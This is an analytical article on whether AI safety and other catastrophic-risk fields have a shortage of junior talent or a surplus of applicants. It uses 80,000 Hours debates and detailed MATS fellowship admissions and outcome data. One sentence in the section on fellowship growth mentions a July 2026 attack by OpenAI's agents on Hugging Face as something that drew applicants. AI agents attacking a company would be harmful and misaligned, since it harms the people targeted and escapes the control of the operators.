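# Junior applicants in AI safety and talent shortages in other catastrophic-risk fields

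## What counts as too many applicants and what counts as a shortage

Catastrophic-risk fields aim to prevent or survive events that could kill a large share of humanity. They include AI safety, biosecurity, nuclear risk and resilience.

AI safety covers the technical research and policy work meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe, either through misuse or because its developers lose control of it. Researchers in the field work at AI companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, non-profits such as the Center for AI Safety, government institutes and universities.

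Biosecurity is the effort to prevent, detect and contain dangerous disease outbreaks, including those caused by a deliberate release or a laboratory accident. Its employers are public-health and defence agencies, universities, biotechnology companies and a smaller number of non-profits.

People in nuclear risk try to make nuclear weapons less likely to be used by working on arms control, protecting weapons material, and studying deterrence and crises. They work for governments, international agencies, national laboratories, university centres and policy non-profits such as the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The nuclear power industry is separate from this field, so a lack of welders or reactor operators there would be a general workforce shortage, meaning a lack of workers in a whole industry, whatever its bearing on catastrophic risk.

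Resilience work means preparing to feed people and keep essential services running after a global catastrophe, such as one that blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. Small non-profits and university groups work on it directly, and government emergency planners deal with parts of it.

Newcomers can enter through an ordinary junior post or through a fellowship, which is a fixed-term, usually paid programme with a mentor and a project. MATS, which places people with AI safety researchers, is one example. Some newcomers want to do research, while others are generalists, who work in operations, programme management, communications or field-building (bringing new people into a field and training them).

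### The complaint against the career advisers

Much of the encouragement to enter these fields comes from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives free career advice to people who want their work to do as much good as possible. It is part of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out where money and effort help most. 80,000 Hours' *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career* lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the US government, the think tank RAND and the Nuclear Threat Initiative among the places where people it has advised now work.

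*80,000 Hours says we need more people* (Nick, February 2026) contrasted this encouragement with the job market. Every new role on the 80,000 Hours job board seemed to attract hundreds of applicants, many with elite credentials. Nick wrote that if employers had money and strong candidates but still barely grew, they seemed to have enough staff already. Conor Barnes, who manages the job board, replied that applicants with excellent credentials often lack the specific skills and background knowledge a role requires. He also said that a problem may need more people even when the organisations working on it lack the managers to absorb them.

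Nick disagreed. He argued that an employer with 300 good applicants can wait for the one who needs least training, which is how employers behave when labour is plentiful, whereas technology companies during the pandemic hired imperfect candidates and trained them. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a very large company can absorb some failed hires, and the organisations that 80,000 Hours surveyed in 2018 each had fewer than 30 people. Nick also asked why, if management is the bottleneck, more money does not go into managers and training. That objection is harder to answer. The closest the thread came was to say that the movement has little experience of growing organisations and gains it slowly. Another commenter compared the situation to a restaurant that advertises its tacos all over the city and runs out after fifty customers, so that everyone else has made the trip for nothing,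 however good the tacos are.

The advisers had conceded part of this in an earlier public question session, *We're the 80,000 Hours Career Advising team*. A reader reported applying to more than five AI safety fellowships that had 500 to 3,000 per cent more applicants than places, or 6 to 31 applicants per place. Hoskin called the lack of mentorship and jobs a frustrating bottleneck, and said the shortage of mentors lowers the value of trying to enter technical AI safety "on the margin", though trying is often still a good move for someone well suited to it. The advisers thought the bottleneck was much smaller for people who enter through academia or software engineering, and for those who work on governance. They also argued that machine-learning skills keep their value for people who never get a safety job.

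A marginal applicant is one additional person applying, given everyone who applies already. The counterfactual value of applying is the good it does compared with what would have happened otherwise, including who would have filled the place. A field can badly need work done and still gain little from its next applicant. Barnes made a similar distinction in a 2025 comment on *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?*, a post by another frustrated applicant (Ball, 2025). He wrote that even if the movement has all the people it can employ, the problems it works on still need more. Both claims may be true, but only the first helps an applicant estimate the odds of being hired.

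### Talent, money and supervision

An organisation or field is talent-constrained if it would gain more from one more suitable hire than from the money the hire costs. It is funding-constrained if it has suitable candidates and projects but cannot pay for them. The EA Forum's reference page *Talent vs. funding constraints* compares two organisations with ten staff each. One has $5 million a year and has searched for a year without finding anyone suitable. The other has under $1 million, can only just cover its costs, and has had to pass over several good people who wrote in. Most real employers fall between these two, so Effective Altruism Concepts' *Talent constraints vs funding constraints* treats the two conditions as ends of a spectrum.

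80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'*, published in 2018 to correct the organisation's own earlier language, points out that an employer can lack both money and people, or neither, which a spectrum cannot show. Several organisations in 80,000 Hours' survey that year reported neither shortage. They may instead be limited by supervision capacity, the number of juniors that a field's experienced people can mentor or manage well at one time. A group with two senior researchers, each with time for three juniors, can supervise six, however many people apply.

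80,000 Hours has also tested for talent constraint by asking whether a person would typically contribute more to an organisation by taking a job there than by "earning to give", that is, working elsewhere for high pay and donating. It acknowledges in a footnote that this test can make one organisation look more talent-constrained than another that needs a hire just as much. For example, an organisation that needs a community organiser will look more constrained than one that needs a chief operating officer, only because community organisers could not earn and donate as much elsewhere. Comparing a hire's contribution with what the hire costs avoids this problem.

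### Four kinds of evidence

Labour economists have no universally accepted definition of "labor shortage", as Barnow, Trutko and Piatak (2013) note in *How Do We Know Occupational Labor Shortages Exist?* The Migration Advisory Committee, which advises the British government on immigration, has to decide in practice which occupations are short of workers. Its *MAC Call for Evidence on the Shortage Occupation List* (2023) counts an occupation as short when employers struggle to find enough workers with the skills to fill their vacancies. The committee looks for several signs together. According to its *Assessing labour*, a shortage should show up in high vacancy rates, rising employment and upward pressure on wages. Catastrophic-risk fields are too small and too new to have official statistics of this sort, so arguments about them rely on four rougher kinds of evidence.

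**Applications per place.** Ball had applied for about 25 roles since January 2025 and found that each had hundreds of candidates, mostly 300 to 400 and in one case more than 1,200. These roles spanned several causes, so the counts describe the movement's job market, not just AI safety's. They also vary widely by employer. A staff member at 80,000 Hours replied that her five hiring rounds there had drawn 110, 91, 137, 112 and 107 applicants.

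The usual summary of such counts is the acceptance rate, meaning offers divided by applications to one programme. This can differ greatly from the share of distinct people who find a place somewhere. If ten programmes have ten places each and each receives 100 applications, the acceptance rate at each is 10 per cent. There is a place for everybody if the same 100 people applied to all ten, but 900 people go without if 1,000 different people applied once each. Telling these situations apart requires a count of distinct applicants across programmes.

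Many applications are also unsuitable. One commenter guessed that over 800 of the 1,200 in Ball's largest case were automated or careless, but offered no data. Employers also increase the numbers by encouraging everyone to apply, including people unsure of their fit, according to a comment under *Why you might be getting rejected from junior operations*. The 80,000 Hours recruiter defended this practice because some good candidates, particularly women and members of ethnic minorities, tend to rule themselves out. Low hiring rates are normal even without such encouragement. 80,000 Hours put the typical range at 1 to 10 per cent of applicants, so an employer hiring at three times the typical rate would still reject at least 70 per cent.

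**Vacancies.** The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (1999) warned that vacancies do not establish a shortage. A post may stay open because the pay is poor or the employer is in no hurry. Vacancy counts can also understate need. Employers fill many senior roles by approaching people they know, without advertising. One of Ball's respondents recommended this because employers learn more from a trusted colleague than from a CV. An organisation that needs staff but has no money to hire them does not advertise, and one whose managers are fully stretched may not open a post either. Counts from job boards also depend on what the compilers choose to list. The 80,000 Hours board listed 715 jobs in mid-2025, but its compilers select the jobs they consider most promising across many causes, so the figure is not a full count for any field.

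**Employers' statements.** Employers lose nothing by saying they need talent. An opinion piece in Common Dreams (2021) argues that many American employers complain of shortages in good times and bad, more often than not because they will not raise wages enough. Equitable Growth's *Is there a skilled labor shortage?* finds industry claims of shortages vague and often contradictory. Jobs and Skills Australia (2025) cautions that even its official list of occupations in shortage gives an employer-focused view.

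Surveys can put a dollar value on a shortage, but the figures need careful reading. In 2017 and 2018, 80,000 Hours asked leaders of EA organisations how much in donations they would give up to keep a recent hire. The median answers were several hundred thousand dollars for a junior hire and millions for a senior one. Readers took this as proof of a desperate shortage and wondered why the same organisations turned good people away. In *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value*, 80,000 Hours (2018) explained that the question was about people the employer had already found, trained and come to trust. The employer would have to do all of that again for the next hire, who would have a fair chance of not working out. An organisation with no good use for more donations will also give a high figure, because the money means little to it.

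A later survey asked EA leaders to put a dollar value on the gap between their first and second choice for a post, and the medians were $50,000 for junior staff and $225,000 for senior staff. Ball objected that only seven people had answered. Another commenter doubted that employers could rank candidates so finely, since the same round with different test questions might well produce a different winner. His doubt is about selection validity, the correlation between applicants' scores and their later performance. If that correlation is low, the gap between the top two candidates on a shortlist may be mostly noise.

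Of the four, **pay** is the hardest to fake, because an employer who is short of people should be willing to offer more. Vipul Naik suggested in 2014 that "talent-constrained" organisations may just be paying too little, according to the EA Forum's reading list on *Talent vs funding constraints*. In these fields, however, flat pay is weak evidence against a shortage, because governments pay on fixed scales and non-profits answer to donors who dislike high salaries. In 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, Todd reports from interviews with biomedical researchers that laboratories, too, in effect pay the best scientists the same as their colleagues, though the best often produce far more.

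Raising pay to attract a new hire is also expensive if a small team has to give everyone the same rise to be fair. 80,000 Hours gives the example of an employer with ten equally paid staff who must raise salaries by 10 per cent to attract one more. If everyone gets the rise, the wage bill goes from 10 to 12.1 times the old salary, so the new hire costs 2.1 old salaries. Candidates who care more about the cause than about money may hardly respond to higher pay anyway. Rising pay for a particular role is therefore good evidence of a shortage, but flat pay at a charity or a ministry is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

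### A surplus and a shortage in one field

A field can have hundreds of applicants per role and still have roles it can't fill, because the applicants usually aren't the people it lacks. 80,000 Hours compares a talent gap to a "tool gap", where what matters is which tool is missing. Its list of what AI safety lacked in 2018 was narrow: machine-learning researchers able to do field-defining work, operations staff who could run a small non-profit, strategy researchers for questions that nobody had yet put in order, and people with the standing to hold influential government jobs. A field short of all these people can still have no use for a few hundred more able graduates.

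A commenter on the 2018 explanation divided the market roughly by seniority. The commenter said employers would take almost anyone ready to lead a research group or run an organisation's operations, since such people add little to existing managers' workload. Junior roles have broader requirements and come with training and close supervision, so good candidates outnumber the places. The commenter worried that a 23-year-old consultant would hear that the field needs talent, give up a promising career, and end up applying for jobs indefinitely.

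A shortage of senior people can produce a surplus of junior applicants. If a field has filled only four of its ten senior posts, and each senior person can supervise three juniors, it has 12 junior places. With 300 applicants, that is 25 for each place. Another 100 applicants would raise the ratio to about 33 without adding any places. Filling the six empty senior posts would increase the number of places to 30, so the original 300 applicants would amount to ten for each place.

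Little data distinguishes an excess of applicants from a shortage. One attempt comes from animal advocacy, a neighbouring part of the movement, where a recruiter replied to Ball with figures on about 3,000 jobs that her organisation published between 2021 and 2024. Employers advertised 18 per cent of about 380 "high-impact" roles a second time, against 2.5 per cent of the rest. A repeated advertisement is better evidence of a shortage than a statement of need, since it suggests that an employer searched and failed. But the recruiter's definition of "high-impact" already included known skill bottlenecks, which explains some of the difference.

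## MATS: admissions to one AI safety fellowship, 2022 to 2026

MATS is a non-profit fellowship that has placed newcomers with established AI safety researchers since late 2021. Its initials first stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars and now stand for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security. Fellows spend 10 to 12 weeks in Berkeley or London, working full time on a project under one or more mentors from organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Redwood Research. According to *Autumn 2026*, MATS's page for the current programme, they get at least an hour a week with a mentor, plus help from a research manager on MATS's staff. Afterwards they can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. Roughly 80 per cent of those who applied for one in recent cohorts got it, so nearly all the competition is for places in the initial programme.

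Mentors make the final choice of fellows. Applicants first pick broad tracks, such as empirical research or policy. Those who advance then apply to "streams" within the tracks, each led by one or more mentors with their own research agenda. MATS compares this to applying to PhD supervisors. A cohort has about 120 fellows and about 100 mentors, so MATS could not grow much without finding more mentors or giving each mentor more fellows.

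### The acceptance rate since 2022

MATS accepted 33 per cent of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications, and 4.3 per cent in summer 2025. Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, gave both figures in the comments on his post *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025). He put the 2025 rate at about 7 per cent among people who completed every stage of the application, and said MATS had also become much more selective about mentors.

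The rate for summer 2026 was 5.7 per cent, according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned collection of 31 short analyses dated 10 May 2026. Its author had MATS's internal records for five cohorts and wrote to help design the autumn 2026 round, so evidently worked for MATS or closely with it. It is unclear whether MATS published the collection or endorses its conclusions. The methods notes refer to the project files of an AI coding assistant, which probably did a good part of the work. The prose contradicts the tables in several places, so the counts that follow come from the tables.

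It is hard to tell whether MATS became easier or harder to enter between 2025 and 2026. The 2026 rate of 5.7 per cent is higher than one figure for 2025, 4.3 per cent, but lower than the other, 7 per cent. *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, one of the 31 analyses, counts 1,454 completed applications for summer 2025. Seven per cent of that is about 100 places, which is 4.3 per cent of about 2,350 people, so around 900 people seem to have started the process without completing it. For summer 2026 MATS shortened the form, which most people could then finish in one to two hours according to its guide for applicants, and completed applications rose to 2,210. Some of the new applicants would probably have given up halfway through the old form, but now count as rejected.

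MATS gives no applicant numbers in its calls for autumn 2026 and winter 2027, so summer 2026 is the latest round with a known acceptance rate. MATS also moved to three cohorts a year with the autumn round, which gives people more chances to reapply. *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* counts 569 people in the summer 2026 pool, about 26 per cent, who had applied before. If rounds were independent, someone with a 5.7 per cent chance in each of three rounds would have a 16 per cent chance of getting in at least once. Rounds aren't quite independent, since a weak applicant tends to stay weak, but the rate for a single round still understates the share of applicants who eventually get a place.

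### From 2,203 applicants to 126 offers

*How many applicants made it to each stage?* counts 2,203 applicants for summer 2026, after removing seven duplicates. A large language model screened their forms for a minimum standard and passed 1,991 of them. Language models then scored the remaining applicants' materials against rubrics, and 804 people went on to apply to particular streams. Mentors therefore never considered almost two-thirds of the applicants. They took 519 of the 804 further, usually with a work test or an interview, and ranked 189. MATS made offers to 126 and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

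The scoring formula for the empirical track weights research skills at 50 per cent, technical execution at 35 per cent and soft skills at 15 per cent. Technical execution is itself 50 per cent machine-learning engineering, 30 per cent software engineering and 20 per cent mathematics. MATS also multiplied the research score by 1.0, 0.85 or 0.60, depending on how close the applicant's experience was to the relevant streams. The top research mark of 4 would therefore add 2 points to the total for an applicant from a directly relevant field, but only 1.2 for one from a distant field. This discount is heavy given that MATS tells applicants it looks for talent "that traditional pipelines might overlook".

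An applicant's chances depended heavily on this score. *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* shows that 29 per cent of the top fifth of the empirical pool ended up on at least one mentor's list, compared with 1 to 3 per cent of the bottom three-fifths. The comparison is partly circular, because the score decided who reached the mentors. Even so, the average of 5.7 per cent describes few applicants, since a strong candidate had perhaps a one-in-four chance and most of the others had almost none.

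The waiting list is the best indication of how many suitable people MATS turned away for lack of places. Mentors thought 189 applicants good enough to rank, 1.5 times as many as received offers. The true surplus may be larger, since a mentor with room for one fellow has little reason to rank ten. Still, these numbers don't justify counting all 2,077 people without an offer as researchers the field has wasted.

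Applicants could choose several tracks and chose between one and two on average, so the rows of this table add up to more than the totals above.

| Track | Applied | Reached mentors' review | Ranked | Offers | Offers per 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 638 | 147 | 107 | 6.4 |
| Technical governance | 373 | 157 | 25 | 20 | 5.4 |
| Theory | 687 | 229 | 75 | 36 | 5.2 |
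| Policy and strategy | 445 | 201 | 30 | 17 | 3.8 |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 69 | 14 | 6 | 2.2 |

Empirical research, mostly experiments on AI models, had the most applicants, and they were the most likely to receive an offer. People who had ticked it received 107 of the 126 offers. Policy applicants passed the early stages more often than anyone else (45 per cent reached the mentors, against 38 per cent in the empirical track), but mentors then accepted them at half the empirical rate. A shortage of places with policy mentors would produce this pattern, and so would scoring that was too generous to policy applicants. The comparison is also uncertain because applicants could tick more than one track. Someone who ticked both theory and empirical research counts in both rows, whichever mentor made the offer.

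### How well the selection works

An acceptance rate doesn't show whether a programme turns away the right people. MATS has better data on this than most employers, because its mentors rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission.

In three cohorts, MATS gave applicants the same commercial coding test, made by CodeSignal. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares the scores with admission and with the ratings. The measure for admission is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen successful applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The AUCs for the three cohorts were 0.71, 0.70 and 0.78. Reviewers could see the scores when they chose, which makes these results less impressive.

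Among admitted fellows, test scores did not predict mentors' overall ratings. The correlation between the two was −0.11 in a cohort of 57 fellows, −0.18 in one of 70 and +0.02 in one of 71, where 1 would mean that the two rankings agreed exactly. In groups of this size, chance alone can move a correlation by about 0.25 in either direction. Pooled, the three cohorts give a correlation of roughly −0.09, with a margin of error of about 0.14, so any positive relationship is very weak at most.

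Application materials as a whole were more predictive. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combined the coding test with education, relevant experience and, in the two later cohorts, reviewers' scores for qualities such as publication record and motivation. Together these features explained 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in mentors' ratings, in groups of 57, 67 and 55 fellows. Those figures are probably too high, because a model with seven or more features and fewer than 70 people will explain about a tenth of the variation by chance, even if none of the features matters. The 8 per cent in the earliest cohort is about what chance would produce. Reviewers' scores for publication record were the most consistent useful signal, according to the summary of the cross-cohort findings. They helped to predict both the ratings and whether fellows later published.

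An error in the opposite direction makes any selection method look worse than it is, because mentors can rate only the people MATS admitted. Suppose a score has a correlation of 0.5 with later performance among all applicants, and a programme admits the top 5.7 per cent on that score alone. Everyone admitted has a similar, very high score, so differences in score can't explain much of the difference in performance. If both measures follow a bell curve, the correlation among those admitted falls to about 0.2. This effect, called range restriction, appears in a milder form in MATS's own data. The combined score for empirical applicants predicted mentors' rankings with an AUC of 0.82 in the whole pool, but only 0.68 among those who had already passed the cut.

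Selection can even make scores on a useful test correlate negatively with mentors' ratings of the people admitted. Reviewers weighed the coding test against other qualities, so applicants who did badly on it got in only if they were impressive in some other way, such as knowing a lot about AI safety. The summer 2025 results fit this explanation. Coding scores had a correlation of −0.33 with mentors' ratings of both safety knowledge and commitment to the mission, but only −0.08 with ratings of research execution.

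The analysis recommends that MATS drop the coding test or give it less weight. The data support giving it less weight, at least when comparing applicants who passed. They can't show that the test is useless as a minimum standard, because mentors never rated the applicants it kept out.

The ratings are also a rough guide to performance. *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* reports that a fellow who scores well on one of the four dimensions tends to score well on all of them, and that a single overall impression accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. Mentors also differ in how strictly they mark, and a good applicant can end up with an unlucky project, neither of which an application form could predict. The author concludes that MATS can identify the applicants least likely to succeed, but that fine ranking among the top fifth is "largely guesswork". Someone who narrowly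 missed a place therefore has a fair reason not to treat the rejection as a verdict on their ability. This uncertainty also limits what MATS can gain from choosing among a still larger pool.

### Whether the fellows have become better or worse

Mentors' ratings show little sign that MATS fellows are improving, as they should be if the program now chooses from far more applicants per place. The table gives the average rating out of ten and the share of fellows rated at least eight, both from *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, alongside the number of completed applications.

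| Cohort | Completed applications | Average rating | Rated 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | 7.20 | 22% |
| Winter 2025 | 878 | 7.34 | 33% |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | 7.16 | 25% |
| Winter 2026 | 1,296 | 7.52 | 40% |

The cohort with the most applicants had the lowest average rating. Winter 2026 looks better, but its overall rating had to be constructed by a slightly different method. MATS introduced some central review of applications for that cohort, so the improvement may be real, though one cohort is weak evidence. Cohorts also grew over the longer run, and keeping quality steady while admitting more people would be something of an achievement. Ratings could also have stayed flat despite an improvement if mentors came to expect more.

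Kidd and Oliver Habryka disagreed about the same question in the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*. Kidd, who declared a conflict of interest as the founder of a safety organisation, had written that the bar at MATS had risen with every programme for four years. Habryka, who heads Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, replied that the typical fellow had obviously been getting worse for several cohorts. He claimed that half the fellows could not really say why AI might threaten human survival by the end of a recent programme. He accepted that they might be better machine-learning researchers than their predecessors, but thought they were worse contributors to the field.

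Kidd pointed to the falling acceptance rate and said that mentors' ratings, job placements and coding scores had consistently risen. Based on his own experience, he thought the claim about half the fellows was wrong. He agreed that fellows now spend much more time on experiments than on reading about strategy, but thought this was good because most mentors want people who can carry out research and believe they can learn to judge what to research later, on the job.

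Habryka replied that his theory also predicts a falling acceptance rate. As a fellowship becomes a route to prestigious and highly paid jobs, it draws more people who want the jobs and have learned to look like good candidates, so its acceptance rate would drop while its selection got worse. He is right that a low rate can't show whether selection is getting better or worse, because the number of applicants reflects only how attractive the programme is.

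The selection analysis weakens two of Kidd's other measures. When he wrote, the latest cohort with mentor ratings was summer 2025, and average ratings had risen slightly and then fallen over the three most recent cohorts. Coding scores may well have risen, but in this programme they have no visible connection to how mentors judge a fellow's work. Habryka offered only his impressions of the fellows he had met. Mentors rate fellows' knowledge of AI safety, but their four ratings are so closely correlated that a decline in that knowledge alone could be hard to detect.

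A participant who had attended both the fourth cohort and the eighth, in summer 2025, gave a more mixed account. They guessed that quality had gone down slightly, with fewer people who stood out, although the fourth cohort had more who were very weak. Some fellows in the eighth seemed never to have thought much about catastrophic risk, but most were very concerned about it. According to one explanation in the thread, quality could fall without any failure of selection because the early cohorts took in people who had cared about AI safety for years, leaving fewer of them for each new and larger cohort.

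Another commenter blamed the choice of mentors and accused MATS of dropping those who worked on the hardest problems in favour of easier but useless research. Kidd replied that the complaint concerned two mentors, that both did important work, and that a committee including experts in their field had informed a difficult decision. The same critic later called MATS the most impressively well-run organisation he had come across. He objected to the research priorities of the field as a whole and said little about the fellows' ability.

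Much of this dispute is about what makes a good fellow. The shift Kidd describes is progress if the field mainly needs people to run experiments. But if it mainly needs people who can work out which experiments matter, a programme could attract thousands of applicants and still become more likely each year to choose the wrong ones.

### What alumni go on to do

In its call for autumn 2026, MATS counted 527 alumni and said that 80 per cent of those who had graduated before 2025 were working in AI safety or security. In its winter 2027 call, a few months later, it counted 631 alumni and gave a figure of 75 per cent for those who had graduated before 2026. The second figure may be lower only because it includes a newer group that has had less time to find work. In both calls, MATS said that 10 per cent of alumni had co-founded AI safety start-ups.

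The more detailed evidence comes from a voluntary survey in the third quarter of 2025, which 123 alumni answered. MATS had supported more than 500 researchers by the following January, so the respondents were roughly a quarter of the total. According to the selection analysis, the survey leans heavily towards engaged and successful alumni. People who left the field have less reason to respond.

Of the 106 respondents matched to a cohort, between 83 and 100 per cent in each cohort reported working at an AI safety organisation. Most cohorts are tiny, with as few as four respondents. In the summer 2025 cohort, all 15 respondents reported a safety organisation as their current type of employer, and 87 per cent also reported a leading AI company. Either the two categories overlap almost completely or the coding was wrong, so the table does not reliably separate alumni at non-profits from those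 at AI companies.

Publication records cover more alumni and are less favourable. Of 42 people whose last cohort was summer 2024, 62 per cent had published at least one paper, compared with 94 per cent of the 33 who stayed for that cohort's extension. The extension gives fellows more time to publish, but MATS also selects fellows for it based on the quality of their work, so the extension doesn't explain the whole difference.

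In the survey, alumni most often said that MATS had helped them by increasing their skills (32 mentions), but 30 named a stronger CV, 24 named professional connections and 21 named a reference from their mentor. Skills add to what the field can do, whereas a better CV or reference may only move one applicant ahead of another for the same job, unless it helps an employer find someone it would otherwise have missed.

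These figures don't show what alumni would have done without MATS. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, an earlier survey, asked them directly. One respondent wrote that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, would not exist without the programme. Another, from the research group Timaeus, thought something like its research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later. These are informed guesses by people who benefited a good deal from the programme. A fairer test would compare fellows with applicants who just missed a place, starting with the 63 on the summer 2026 waiting list, whom mentors also thought worth ranking.

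## Other AI safety fellowships and the entry-level job market

MATS accepted 5.7 per cent of its applicants in summer 2026, and some other AI safety fellowships accept a smaller share. Pivotal, which runs a nine-week research fellowship in London, typically accepts around 3 per cent and says similar programmes accept between 1 and 5 per cent. Its summer 2026 cohort had about 25 places, so a 3 per cent rate would mean roughly 800 applicants.

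Some of the other figures are hearsay. Yeedrag (2025), a pseudonymous applicant to seven programmes, passed on some of their acceptance rates in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*. ERA, a paid, in-person fellowship, apparently made offers to about 1 per cent of applicants. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, which offers unpaid, part-time, remote projects lasting three months, accepted around 18 per cent in autumn 2025.

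SPAR has since become much more selective. Kairos (2026), the non-profit that runs it, reported 6,000 applications for the latest round and expected to accept "well over 500" people, or about 8 per cent.

| Programme | Format | Places | Acceptance rate | Basis for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal, summer 2026 | Full-time | About 25 | About 3% | Pivotal's typical figure |
| ERA, winter 2026 | Full-time | Unknown | About 1% | One applicant's recollection |
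| SPAR, autumn 2025 | Part-time | 309 | About 18% | One applicant's recollection |
| SPAR, autumn 2026 | Part-time | Over 500 | About 8% | Kairos's counts |

The broadest survey of the field is *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of posts on hiring. Its author found that many research fellowships accept under 3 per cent, but drew this from research that was still unpublished. The author also expected 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish research programmes in 2026. Kairos and Constellation had given the same range in April 2026, so the two estimates may not be independent. (Constellation is an AI safety centre in Berkeley that runs its own fellowships.)

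That total combines very different programs. If it includes SPAR, the 500 or more places in SPAR's autumn round alone would make up at least a fifth of it. A commenter on *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) thought it "wild" to put SPAR in the same category as ERA, because SPAR is part-time and unpaid, while ERA is a competitive full-time job for its duration. Someone who needs an income can't treat SPAR as a substitute for ERA.

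### Whether places have kept up with interest

Pivotal's staff have guessed that acceptance rates across AI safety programmes stayed roughly constant for about two years because programmes added places as interest grew. Pivotal grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. On this view, the best fellows have probably become more exceptional, but the last person admitted is about as strong as before.

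SPAR's growth fits that account until early 2026. It offered 46 projects in spring 2025, 80 that autumn by Kairos's count, and more than 130 in spring 2026. If the spring 2026 projects took as many people each as the autumn ones, there were about 500 places for 2,400 applications. That acceptance rate of about 21 per cent is close to the 18 per cent that yeedrag reported for the previous round.

Applications then rose to 6,000 within six months, outpacing the number of places. Kairos noticed that weak applications had increased faster than strong ones, so a good applicant's chances fell by less than the overall acceptance rate did. Many applicants said that a recent event had drawn them to the field, such as the release of Claude Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, or the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At least part of the surge therefore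 came from people new to the field.

### When the same people apply everywhere

Acceptance rates would also fall if the number of applicants stayed the same and each applied to more programmes. Suppose 1,000 people all apply to the same five programmes, each with 40 places. Each programme reports an acceptance rate of 4 per cent, but up to 200 people, or 20 per cent, get a place. If each person had applied to only one programme, with 200 applicants at each, all five would have reported 20 per cent and the same number of people would have got in.

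The number of people who get a place also depends on how much the programmes agree about whom they want. If each picked at random, about 185 people would receive at least one offer, because the chance of five rejections is 0.96 to the fifth power, or 81.5 per cent. If all five picked the same 40 people, the other 960 would at first receive no offers. If the programmes ran at the same time, those 40 could each accept only one offer, which would free 160 places for people on the waiting lists. But if the programmes ran one after another, the same 40 people could attend all five.

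Real programmes seem to agree only partly on which applicants to accept. yeedrag received offers from SPAR, ERA and Astra, Constellation's paid fellowship, but not from MATS, despite a perfect score on the MATS coding test. ERA supposedly accepts a far smaller share of applicants than MATS. yeedrag accepted the Astra offer and withdrew from LASR, a London programme, before the final interview, so ERA and LASR could consider someone else.

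Some people take several places over time. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go*, Clay examined 647 LinkedIn profiles of people who had attended nine fellowships, including MATS, ERA, Pivotal and GovAI, which trains people in AI governance, and found that 21.5 per cent had done at least one other fellowship. If the same share of successful applicants in the example took two places each, the 200 places would go to about 165 people. This adjustment is rough, because Clay counted fellowships over several years and people often leave the less prestigious ones off their profiles. A second fellowship isn't necessarily a waste. One commenter pointed out that some people may need six months to change careers when others need three.

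SPAR applicants can apply to several projects in a single round, and each project's mentor judges them separately. According to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, 13 per cent of people who applied to one or two projects in autumn 2025 got a place, compared with 20 per cent of those who applied to three to five and 33 per cent of those who applied to six to ten.

People who submitted more applications had better odds, but the improvement was smaller than it would have been if the outcomes were independent. If 1.5 applications on average give a 13 per cent chance of success, each has about a 9 per cent chance. Four independent applications would then give a 31 per cent chance of at least one success and eight would give 52 per cent, well above the real figures. Applicants rejected by one mentor are evidently more likely than average to be rejected by the next. The benefit of applying more may be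 even smaller than the raw figures suggest, because people who write ten applications are probably keener, and perhaps better prepared, than people who write one.

*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* collected rejection letters from more than 20 organisations and found that almost all advised the reader to reapply. Many organisations sent the same letter to every rejected applicant, so someone who just missed a place got the same advice as someone with little prospect of ever getting one.

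Kairos is piloting a shared database called Talent Commons, in which organisations can record programme participants and job applicants who consent. It might eventually provide the missing count of distinct applicants, at least for organisations that join.

### Programmes with places left over

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many research fellowships accept fewer people than they have capacity for, as do at least a few of the 15 to 20 fellowships in policy and governance. It gives no numbers for individual programmes, but a fellowship can have a low acceptance rate and still have unfilled places. If one with 30 places admitted 25 of 1,000 applicants, its acceptance rate would be 2.5 per cent, and it would have rejected the others because it thought they fell short, not because it ran out of space.

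Pivotal also seems to lack some of the applicants it wants. It pays $1,000 to anyone who recommends someone it later accepts, which would make little sense if it already had plenty of equally good candidates.

Other programmes run out of places. SPAR tells rejected applicants that mentors often have more strong candidates than openings, and MATS had a waiting list. Both problems can occur within the same programme, because mentors want particular skills and applicants favour well-known names. In autumn 2025, SPAR's most popular project drew 249 applications, while its least popular drew five.

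Some programmes may be leaving places empty while rejecting people who would have done well in them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argues that programmes lose many promising people to noisy selection, especially where a small team has to read thousands of applications. This is plausible because MATS's selection scores are only weakly related to its mentors' later ratings.

### From a fellowship to a job

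Clay judged that about 80 per cent of the people in his sample were working in AI safety, which matches MATS's figure for its own alumni. The true share is probably lower, because he could find only people who had listed a fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who have left the field have less reason to list one. The sample also included people who were still in a fellowship. Clay extracted the data with AI tools, had no formal definition of an AI safety job, and warned readers to treat the result as a rough indication. More than half the profiles came from MATS and GovAI, so the result is weaker evidence about the other seven programmes.

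He also estimated that about 30 people, or 4.5 per cent, worked at leading AI companies but outside their safety teams. A commenter wanted a fuller breakdown, because fellows who go on to make AI more powerful could cancel out some of a programme's benefit.

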